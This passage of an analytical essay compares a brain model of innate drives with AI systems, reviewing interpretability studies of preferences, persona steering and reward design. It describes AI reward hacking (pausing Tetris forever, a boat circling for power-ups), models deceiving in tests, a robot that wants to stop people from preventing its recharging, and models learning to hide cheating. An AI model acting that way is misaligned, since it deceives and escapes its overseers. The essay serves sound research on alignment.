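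Pessoa's view therefore rules out a region that does all of a person's caring, but Byrnes's model contains no such region. Pessoa's view is compatible with an innate source of reward. The two views would conflict if the role of the innate circuits also depended on the rest of the network. Activating thirst neurons made hungry mice switch to water only some of the time, so the effect does depend on what else the brain is doing. To test whether the role does too, researchers could activate the same cells in mice that are frightened, caring for pups or fighting a rival. Byrnes's model implies that this should always make water more attractive, even when the mouse acts on a different need. If the cells instead made a frightened mouse hide and a mother neglect her pups, with no greater interest in water, it would be wrong to call them a thirst drive.

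## Whether trained networks have a separate place for goals

An active inference program has a separate place for goals because its programmers store the agent's preferences in their own array. Nobody does this for a large language model. Training adjusts billions of weights together, and none is labelled as knowledge or as a goal. A separate place for goals could still form on its own, but critics argued in 2023 and 2024, mostly from general principles, that this was unlikely. Researchers have since looked inside the models, so some of the critics' claims can now be checked.

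### The critics' case in 2023 and 2024

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (April 2023), Millidge argued that a system able to switch goals has to learn more than its current goal requires. Someone who only drives to the airport needs one route, but a taxi driver has to know the whole city. A network that learns everything from one reward is like the first driver. It keeps only what helps to earn that reward, so it lacks the knowledge it would need if the reward changed.

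Planning each action from scratch is also slow, so it is often more efficient to store good responses and reuse them. Millidge's earlier post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that people act from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when a task is new and they have the energy. Millidge therefore expected both brains and AI systems to be partly modular.

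The argument works well for a network with one task. It is weaker for language models, which learn from text by people with very different aims. A reader commenting on Millidge's 2023 post pointed out that such a model can pursue more or less any goal that a person might plausibly have. The model has already learned much of what this flexibility requires, because it needed that knowledge to predict the text.

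Belrose and Pope went further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They saw no reason to expect training to produce a separate place for goals, because engineers usually get better results by training a whole network on a task than by assembling separately trained parts. They also doubted that a network has any goal beyond its behavioral tendencies.

Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a frog, an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies, and where frogs live, most small black dots are flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about whether the frog was after flies or dots, and he attacked the theory of natural selection because it could not settle which. They reply that there is no precise answer. The frog's behavior works in its surroundings, and both descriptions fit it.

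In a footnote, they add that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation. That seems right, but goals can still be hard to infer from behaviour, because the relevant situation may be one nobody has tried. Looking inside the network might then be the quickest way to find out what it would do.

### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit goal inside a system may reveal little about how the system behaves. They imagine a hospital that uses two programs to plan operations. A language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

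Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. The classifier was trained on past lawsuits, none of which followed a cleaning, so it rates this plan the safest of all. If the language model proposes ten plans, there is about a 0.1% chance that this is one of them, and the system will almost always choose an ordinary, cautious operation. If it proposes 100,000, the cleaning plan will almost certainly be among them, and the same classifier will select it, so the hospital stops operating.

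Belrose and Pope argue that more proposals would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. The classifier responds to simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in its training data, and a plan to clean has more of these features than a plan to blackmail. They accept that a search inside a real network would look different, but expect it to have the same weakness.

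The hospital system nevertheless does well on the swap test. If someone replaces the lawsuit classifier with one that estimates cost, the system immediately uses the same proposals to save money. So it has something like a goal slot, although the slot's contents alone do not determine the system's behaviour.

Its design also resembles Byrnes's Thought Generator and Thought Assessors, except that the Thought Assessors keep learning from outcomes. A classifier that retrained on lawsuits from untreated patients would soon stop recommending endless cleaning. The example is a good warning about crude judges that never learn, but a weak argument against separate judges.

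### Evolution as a counterexample

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the critics' view of goals was probably mostly true of language models but false of humans. He answered their point about training a network as a whole by saying that evolution also optimized organisms as wholes, and organisms still turned out very modular.

Wentworth also thought that an internal mechanism could explain goals just as well as behaviour could. He compared the essay's approach to behaviourism, the school of psychology that avoided talk of inner states, and said that psychologists had abandoned it for good reasons. One of the essay's two authors replied that behaviourism suits networks much better than people, because training algorithms directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. The algorithms do work this way, but many different mechanisms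 could produce the same actions, and a goal slot might be one of them.

Evolution shows that optimizing a whole system can produce separate parts, but it is weaker evidence that training a network will do so. Evolution could shape the brain only through the genome, which holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, sets every weight. A language model with 32 billion weights of 16 bits each holds about 5 × 10¹¹ bits, roughly 85 times as many as the genome. The genome's small size favours parts that can be specified once and reused, and this pressure is much weaker in gradient descent.

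Byrnes argues that the brain needs innate circuits outside the cortex because genes cannot locate a concept that the cortex has yet to learn. Gradient descent can act on concepts after a network has learned them. When training penalizes a rude reply, gradient descent adjusts whichever weights contributed to the rudeness, including connections from concepts the model learned from text. It can therefore build a preference into the same part of the network that holds the knowledge, so Byrnes's main reason for a separate Steering Subsystem does not apply to trained networks.

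One pressure towards modularity does apply to language models as well as animals. An animal that is hungry in the morning may be thirsty by noon, and it benefits from using the same knowledge for both needs. A language model gets a new task with every prompt, so it also benefits from knowledge it can use for many goals.

Byrnes also objected to the essay, arguing that a program is simple to specify if its goal slot contains whatever happens to be there at the start, so simplicity cannot rule out strange goals. He assumed that such a slot exists, however, and was unsure how well the idea of a hidden goal fitted the leading language models of the time.

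### Preferences in language models

If a network has only scattered habits, its choices should often conflict. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and chose the numbers that best explained the model's choices with this formula:

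P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ uses the normal distribution to turn a difference in utility into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and their standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences like those between the sets of plates, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided every pair. The team could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models.

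These results count against the idea that a model has only unrelated habits. They show that something in the network tracks the model's preferences, but not that these preferences govern everything the model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest only a little over 60% of the time. The team also changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, but did so by training it further, which can alter any part of a network.

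Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a part of a model they could adjust directly. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B repeatedly choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000. From these choices they derived a "preference vector", a pattern in the model's activity that is stronger for tasks it prefers. They then used **steering**, which means adding a pattern to a model's activity while it runs. When they added the vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they did the reverse, it chose the first task about 1% of the time. A random pattern had no effect.

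The vector can therefore be used to adjust Gemma's choices. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar vector predicted choices even better, but steering with it did not produce a comparable change.

Even in Gemma, the vector is not a separate place for goals, because it does not specify what the model should want. Normally it scores harmless tasks above harmful ones, but when Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the same vector scored the harmful tasks higher. It seems to represent how good or bad the model judges whatever it is considering, much as valence does in Byrnes's model, while the standard for that judgment comes from elsewhere. The team also found several unrelated vectors that tracked preferences, so Gemma represents preferences in more than one place.

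The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had found something similar in a different model. They identified a direction in its activity that predicted whether it would support statements on contested subjects such as abortion. That direction correlated at 0.995 with one that separated true from false claims about the order of letters. Steering along it changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. For example, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that *i* comes before *h*.

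If language models judge what is good and what is true on the same scale, it will be hard to separate their knowledge from their values. But every task used to compare these judgments asked the model to accept or reject something, so the shared direction may represent only acceptance or rejection. Steering changed what the model said about the alphabet, but the model may still have known it.

### Value attached to a meaningless name

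A preference vector concerns options that the model already has reasons to like or dislike. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether they could make a model prefer an option it had no reason to prefer. Each model wrote short passages about being in two places with arbitrary names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had the model process the same text again, and steered it with a pattern for good or bad feelings only during the passages about one zone. After switching off the steering, they asked the model to choose a zone.

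The words were the same in every condition, and only the intermediate results that a model stores as it reads differed. Five of the seven models still leaned towards a zone they had processed with the good pattern and away from one they had processed with the bad pattern.

In the one model whose training stages the researchers compared, this effect was nearly absent before the model learned to act as an assistant. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimization, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. When the researchers gave this model a tool to adjust its own steering, it often removed the bad pattern but did not tend to give itself the good one, so it showed little sign of wireheading.

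This looks like the way a neutral cue gains value for an animal, except that the effect was about as strong when the passages described another person's visit. The model therefore seems to have recorded that the zone was good, rather than that the model itself had felt good there. Berg and Kaiser found a value that they could adjust, but the model appears to store it as one more fact about the zone, and caring about the zone may consist only of using that fact when choosing.

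### Character as an adjustable part

Some adjustments affect much more than a single choice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to give bad advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. They compared the model's activity before and after this training and found that a feature they called "toxic persona" had become more active. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained versions suppressed them. In a related experiment, training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the bad behavior.

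Research at Anthropic on "persona vectors" reached a similar conclusion in 2025. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as showing that particular directions in a model's activity govern its character traits, and that training can shift its character along them. Lu and colleagues compared three models playing up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The main difference between roles was how closely each resembled the model's usual helpful assistant. Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to take on other identities. In the one model they could check, nearly the same differences between roles existed before assistant training. That training may therefore select a character from a range the model has already learned from text.

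These directions come closer to a goal module than the preference vector does, because changing one makes the model use the same knowledge differently in many situations. But researchers can use them only to choose among characters. They can make GPT-4o more villainous, for example, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they could give it an arbitrary goal, such as filling Osaka with paper cranes.

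### Neurons that forecast success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small program to predict, from a language model's activity, whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and the team calls these "value neurons". Other neurons, which they call "dopamine neurons", tracked changes in the chance of success. Their activity rose when the model found a key step and fell when it made a mistake. The name "reward subsystem" suggests a close match to the brain.

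When the team silenced the 1% of neurons in a single layer that were most important for the prediction, the model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Silencing random neurons hardly affected accuracy. In a separate test, the model's recall of facts stayed about the same.

The team calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons overlap with some that are unusually active anyway. Even if it holds up, the neurons encode only a forecast of how likely the answer is to be correct, which is what "value" means here. A student can forecast an exam result accurately without caring about it. If the neurons held the model's desire to be right, silencing them might make it try less hard or pursue something else, but the experiment showed only that it got worse at maths. The finding therefore doesn't show that the model represents a preference,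 let alone that it has a separate place for goals. A better test would be to reverse the forecast and see whether the model began to look for wrong answers.

### The nearest thing to a goal slot

A model also has to keep track of its current task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small mazes. They could reconstruct a rough map from the model's activity, including its own position and the location of the goal.

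The model also had habits of the kind Belrose and Pope describe. In some mazes, it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When the team removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. So the model represented its goal, but an object that usually matters in such games could still divert it.

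Robots provide stronger evidence. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) covers models that combine language, vision and movement, and reports that editing the activity on the language side could make a robot select the right goal without any instruction. This worked in four of five designs, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. The edits had no effect on the fifth design, which has no separate language pathway. The separation may therefore come more from how engineers designed the robots than from training.

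The code-writing model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied had no separate learning and steering subsystems, yet they could transfer its next step from one program to a program in another language. They traced the step to 122 attention heads, components that gather information from earlier text. By changing the information these heads took from the task description, they could switch the model to a different step halfway through the current one.

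This is the closest of these findings to a goal slot, because the model immediately applies the same programming knowledge to the new step. But the heads do not seem to store the goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task description and comparing it with the code it has written so far. The 122 heads are also not essential, since the model still completed most steps when the team stopped them from reading the task. Its performance fell sharply only when the team did the same to 250 heads.

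If the model rereads its goal from the prompt, the prompt may be the best candidate for a separate place for goals. Replacing "sort this list" with "reverse this list" immediately changes the task without changing the model's knowledge of programming. However, the prompt can set a goal only because training has made the model inclined to follow instructions, and to refuse some of them. A new prompt doesn't replace that inclination.

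## What the steering subsystem corresponds to in an AI system

A language model's inclination to follow instructions comes partly from rewards. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as rewards for the language model. In **reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards**, a program checks the model's work and assigns the reward, for example 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

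The code that computes these rewards, which sits outside the network, is one candidate for the AI counterpart of the Steering Subsystem. The counterpart could also be a part of the trained network, or a reward module that engineers build into a system and keep running while the system operates. The choice matters because people use the brain's two-part design to argue about what AI systems are like inside.

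### Inside the network or outside it

The "value neurons" that Xu and colleagues found in language models only predict a verdict that comes from outside, so in Byrnes's terms they are more like Thought Assessors, which belong to the Learning Subsystem, than a small Steering Subsystem. Silencing value neurons in early layers stopped the "dopamine neurons" in later layers from tracking progress, as one would expect if the later neurons compute changes in the earlier neurons' predictions.

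In language models, the reward code is a better match for the steering subsystem. It produces the rewards that the network learns from, and the network's learning does not alter it. The match is still loose, because the hypothalamus keeps working for life, while a finished language model can run without its reward code. Deleting that code after release would not change the model's answers, whereas a person who lost their innate taste circuits would notice the next time they ate. Most of what a language model knows also comes from an earlier stage, **pretraining**, in which it learns to predict the next word of existing text. The model learns from love letters and ransom notes in the same way, because pretraining involves no judgment of good or bad.

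If the reward code is the counterpart, then the brain's split corresponds to the split between a network and the code that trained it. Every network trained on rewards has that split, regardless of its internal structure, so this split gives no reason to expect a separate goal module inside the network. The Learning Subsystem is a better place to look for evidence of one, but the striatum's values are useless without the particular cortex they developed with, which counts somewhat against finding such a module.

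### A cost module that stays switched on

Some designs do include a permanent reward module. The best known is the one AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he worked at Meta. His **intrinsic cost** module computes a single number for how uncomfortable the system is. The number might rise when a robot is damaged or its battery runs low, and fall when it stands up or sees that people nearby are happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists breaking fixed rules of behaviour as another possible source of discomfort. Engineers write this module, and learning never changes it. LeCun considers this permanence necessary to stop the system from drifting towards bad behaviour.

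The system also has a **critic**, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost, and a learned world model. It uses the world model to predict the results of various actions, then picks the actions with the lowest expected cost.

The table applies the swap test to a finished system under each of the three mappings.

| Counterpart of the Steering Subsystem | Example | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
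| Part of the trained network | Value neurons | Bad forecasts, but no sign so far of a new goal |
| Reward code outside the network | Human feedback, verifiable rewards | None until training resumes |
| Built-in module | LeCun's intrinsic cost | Immediate where the module scores predictions directly, delayed where the critic does |

LeCun's design is the closest of these to the brain. A robot with a new cost module would be much like the woman with a squirrel's drives. LeCun compares the cost module to the amygdala, but on Byrnes's account the amygdala is mostly a learned predictor, which would make it more like the critic.

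The design also shares a problem with the brain. The cost module is fixed, but its input comes from perception and the world model, which learn. An engineer who wants the module to respond to happy people cannot know in advance which pattern in a learned world model will represent them, just as the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will respond to hawks.

### LeCun's program in 2026

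LeCun has since left Meta. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and is building world models at his own company, AMI Labs. His lecture slides from April, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), still present the 2022 architecture as the long-term vision. The planning diagrams show a "task objective" and "guardrail objectives" that act as safety constraints. In one example, a person in a New York office plans a trip to Paris. The top level reduces the distance to Paris, and the level below reduces the distance to the airport. Each level has guardrails, but LeCun does not specify what those would contain. He also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, except to correct the world model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from the system's prediction.

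The company's published research has so far concentrated on the world model. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, trained a stack of world models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below. Training used no rewards. To use the system, someone gives it an image of the situation they want, and the top level looks for actions that minimise

cost = ‖ẑ − g‖²

where ẑ is the predicted final state and g is the goal, both in the network's own representation. Its predictions then become subgoals for the level below. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes a companion project that scaled similar models to 8 billion parameters across several kinds of robot.

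This planner has no innate drives, but it does have a goal slot in the strict sense. If the user supplies a different image, the planner can immediately use the same knowledge to pursue the new goal. What the goal means still depends on what the network has learned. The higher levels retain the robot's position but not the pose of its legs, so at those levels reaching the goal state means getting to the right place in any posture. A version whose levels all shared one representation succeeded only about half as often in the maze.

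### What to write in the module

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that nobody knows what code to put in the cost module to make a powerful AI kind. Some of the drives LeCun suggested could make matters worse. For example, a robot that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging.

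Byrnes tries to fill in the details for the kinder drives himself. In his example, people watch videos from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human praising me right now?" Engineers train a network to predict the scores, freeze it, and put it in the cost module. If people kept thanking the robot, it could then get excellent scores by strapping them to beds and giving them heroin.

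Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own, and discovers that a certain visual texture pleases it more than any person does. That exact outcome may be unlikely, but the example shows two weaknesses. The frozen network has to evaluate scenes unlike any that people scored, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the robot has tried. The robot's search for low-cost plans will tend to find the mistakes in both.

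LeCun's guardrails would face the same test, since somebody has to define them in terms the system can compute. But Byrnes's argument does not show that the problem is unsolvable. He has spent years looking for a solution, and he takes the existence of kind people as evidence that some suitable reward function exists.

### Learning from people

Language models behave fairly well although nobody wrote a kindness module for them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that this is because they get their behaviour largely by imitating people. During pretraining, a model that learns to expect the letter "a" in a given context also learns to output "a" there. In humans, predicting speech doesn't directly produce it, because predicting what a friend will say means predicting sounds, while speaking means sending commands to one's own throat and tongue. People do copy one another, but Byrnes thinks they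 do so because they want to. They may try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, but lose interest if someone they despise does.

He gives the example of seeing Ahmed queue and get an ice cream. An agent with no social drives learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and will join the queue only if it already wants some. A language model that reads many such scenes becomes more likely to write about joining the queue, whether or not it wants anything.

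Byrnes attributes 99% of a language model's competence to imitation. He supports this with made-up probabilities that a model will produce a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after training on verifiable rewards. Pretraining multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings, and the later stages multiply it by 300, or about 8 doublings, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the doublings.

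Even if the real figures were similar, they would not show where a model's character comes from. A few doublings are enough to select among behaviours that pretraining has already made likely. For example, training GPT-4o to give bad advice about cars was enough to make it suggest robbing a bank.

Byrnes's second argument concerns what each stage of training selects for. Suppose 57% of a pretrained model's behaviour is nice and would stay nice, 3% is nice only until betrayal becomes advantageous, and 40% is grumpy or incoherent. Human raters can spot the last group but cannot tell the first two apart. Training that removes the last group therefore leaves the first two at 95% and 5% of behaviour, the same ratio of 19 to 1 as before. Verifiable rewards select for success by any means, so Byrnes expects them to shift the ratio towards betrayal. An agent trained only on rewards would not have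 started with that favourable ratio.

### Approval Reward and ruthless agents

Most people are not ruthless, even though they also learn from rewards. Byrnes attributes this largely to Approval Reward, the innate reward for being well thought of.

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* explains why an ordinary reward for good conduct would not have the same effect as Approval Reward. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes expects that the robot would learn to want to be *noticed* following them, because the reward depends on what the engineer sees. Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts, so someone who considers cheating can feel ashamed before doing anything, even if nobody would ever find out.

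Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain patience. He thinks people who save for three months to buy a car are usually rewarded straight away, by pride in the plan and by telling friends about it, even though they seem to be accepting discomfort now for a reward later. An AI without Approval Reward would pursue distant goals for their results alone. It would also try to keep those goals, since an AI that wants to cure cancer will do more towards a cure if it still wants one tomorrow. He thinks people are more relaxed about changing their values because their friends often admire open-mindedness.

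In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, Byrnes argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it. He knows of only two ways for an AI to find actions that accomplish impressive things: imitating people, or searching for whatever achieves a desired result. He thinks imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence will have to use search. A search turns "it is bad to lie" into "it is bad to get caught lying," unless someone designs the objective to prevent this.

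Older AI systems provide some support. One program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another, which Chen and Macosko describe, was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles collecting power-ups. These cases show that reward-driven systems exploit gaps in their objectives. They are weaker evidence about how such a system would treat people, since neither program had any representation of people.

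### Objections and replies

Readers of the February essay questioned the choice between two methods. One pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, and that a model that started by imitating people might come to pursue results in a human-like way, with human-like limits. The reader added that people invented writing, so a good enough imitation of people should be able to invent things too.

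Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity developed new sciences over such a span, but he thinks current models could not. A model can imitate a student before and after a month of studying category theory, he says, but it cannot imitate the student's learning well enough to learn a subject that nobody has invented. If the models did keep learning, Byrnes argues, they would need some measure of success to select which new ideas to keep, and over the centuries its influence would far outweigh whatever they had absorbed from human text.

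Another reader accepted that the models would need to keep updating their weights, but not that success would be the only influence. Developers could continue to train the models' character alongside their skills, and the models could judge new lessons by the values they already have, as people do. I think this is the better argument as far as it goes, because nothing in the box requires the share of character training to fall towards zero. It is harder to say whether that training would still work on a system much more capable than its trainers, and the reader was also less confident about superintelligence.

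Another objection is that people may not need a special approval circuit. Babies may simply like smiles and learn to produce them, and people may stop scheming because others are clever enough to catch and punish them. Byrnes answers the point about punishment with the example of a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gates open and the guards gone, the prisoner won't stay in the cell, because punishment hasn't taught him to love obedience. This is a good reply about punishment, but a simple liking for smiles could still develop into something like Approval Reward, and Byrnes's own account starts from detectors that are nearly as crude.

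### The prediction and the models of 2026

Byrnes said that concern about deception in language models should grow if training on verifiable rewards expanded enough to create new behaviour, instead of favouring patterns left by pretraining. Developers have since expanded this training a great deal. In February 2026 he still thought the models' abilities came almost entirely from pretraining, and he did not describe them as ruthless. He had earlier cited complaints from heavy users that "reasoning" models lied and cheated more than earlier models.

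The leading models of 2026 are still helpful in most ordinary use, but some have broken rules or deceived people during tests. We would expect such lapses if rewarding success weakens habits learned from people. But the models have kept so much decent behaviour through heavy reinforcement learning that they seem less likely to become ruthless quickly than they did before. Byrnes's most confident prediction is about agents that never learn by imitation, so neither observation tests it.

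A more direct test would give several copies of one pretrained model different amounts of training on verifiable rewards. Half of the copies would also receive continued character training. Researchers could then compare what the copies do when cheating would raise their score and nothing suggests that anyone is watching. If Byrnes is right, cheating should increase with the amount of reward training, and character training should mostly teach the models to hide it.

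### A cortex on its own

Hawkins draws a much more comforting conclusion from a similar picture of the brain. In *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that engineers would get intelligence without the danger if they copied the neocortex and left out the old brain's urges to survive and reproduce.

Byrnes accepts that a cortex by itself would have no goals, but he says nobody plans to build one that way because it would not do anything useful. People will connect it to some source of motivation, and the safety of the result depends on what that source is. An engineer who wants an AI to make money will probably reward it for a growing bank balance, which no animal has a drive to pursue. The AI could then want to stay switched on so that it can make money, even without a survival instinct.

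The system built by Zhang and colleagues illustrates both positions. Its world model learned without rewards, and the system pursues no goal until someone supplies one, as Hawkins would expect. But the researchers supplied goals as soon as they wanted to test what it could do. A robot that only has to cross a simulated maze is harmless because its goals and abilities are limited, and nothing in the world model would prevent either from expanding.

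Hawkins's argument also fits language models poorly because a pretrained model's predictions serve as its actions. Although the model has learned only to predict, it can write something threatening or kind before anyone trains it with rewards.

### Would a richer objective help?

Chen and Macosko think evolution gave animals a large collection of drives that check one another, and that AI lacks an equivalent. Language models have grown much as the cortex did, but developers add human feedback only after most of the training is over. AI may therefore be hard to make safe because of "architectural under-specification," in which powerful learners have objectives that are too simple.

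Chen and Macosko offer this as a suggestion and have no experiment on AI to support it. Their main evidence, the large number of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem, shows that animals have complicated innate machinery, but not that this complexity makes them safe for others. A squirrel's drives are complicated too, and a sociopath's presumably are as well. A complex objective can also fail when the world changes. In one of Chen and Macosko's own examples, caribou migrate by day length even though climate change has shifted the growth of the plants they eat.

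They also note that human feedback often lowers a model's scores on some benchmarks while making it more useful and safer in people's judgment. The lower scores are a real drawback of adding feedback late, but they do not show that a built-in objective would reduce them less. The feedback may also be complex, because the network that predicts people's preferences can learn thousands of distinctions that nobody wrote down.

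The best support comes from simulations by Dulberg and colleagues, in which separate learners for separate needs coped better than a single learner when something went wrong with one need. Drives with diminishing returns also discourage an agent from sacrificing everything else to one drive. Both effects could make an AI less extreme, but an agent could balance food, warmth and curiosity perfectly and still have no concern for anyone else.

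Byrnes makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He thinks a general intelligence probably needs something like curiosity, at least early in its training, and can do without hunger or a fear of spiders. The social drives are the ones that matter for kindness, and nobody yet knows how to write them. Researchers could compare the two views by training some agents on many competing rewards and other agents on a few rewards that include a convincing form of concern for others. If Chen and Macosko are right, the number and balance of the drives should matter even when none of them is social.
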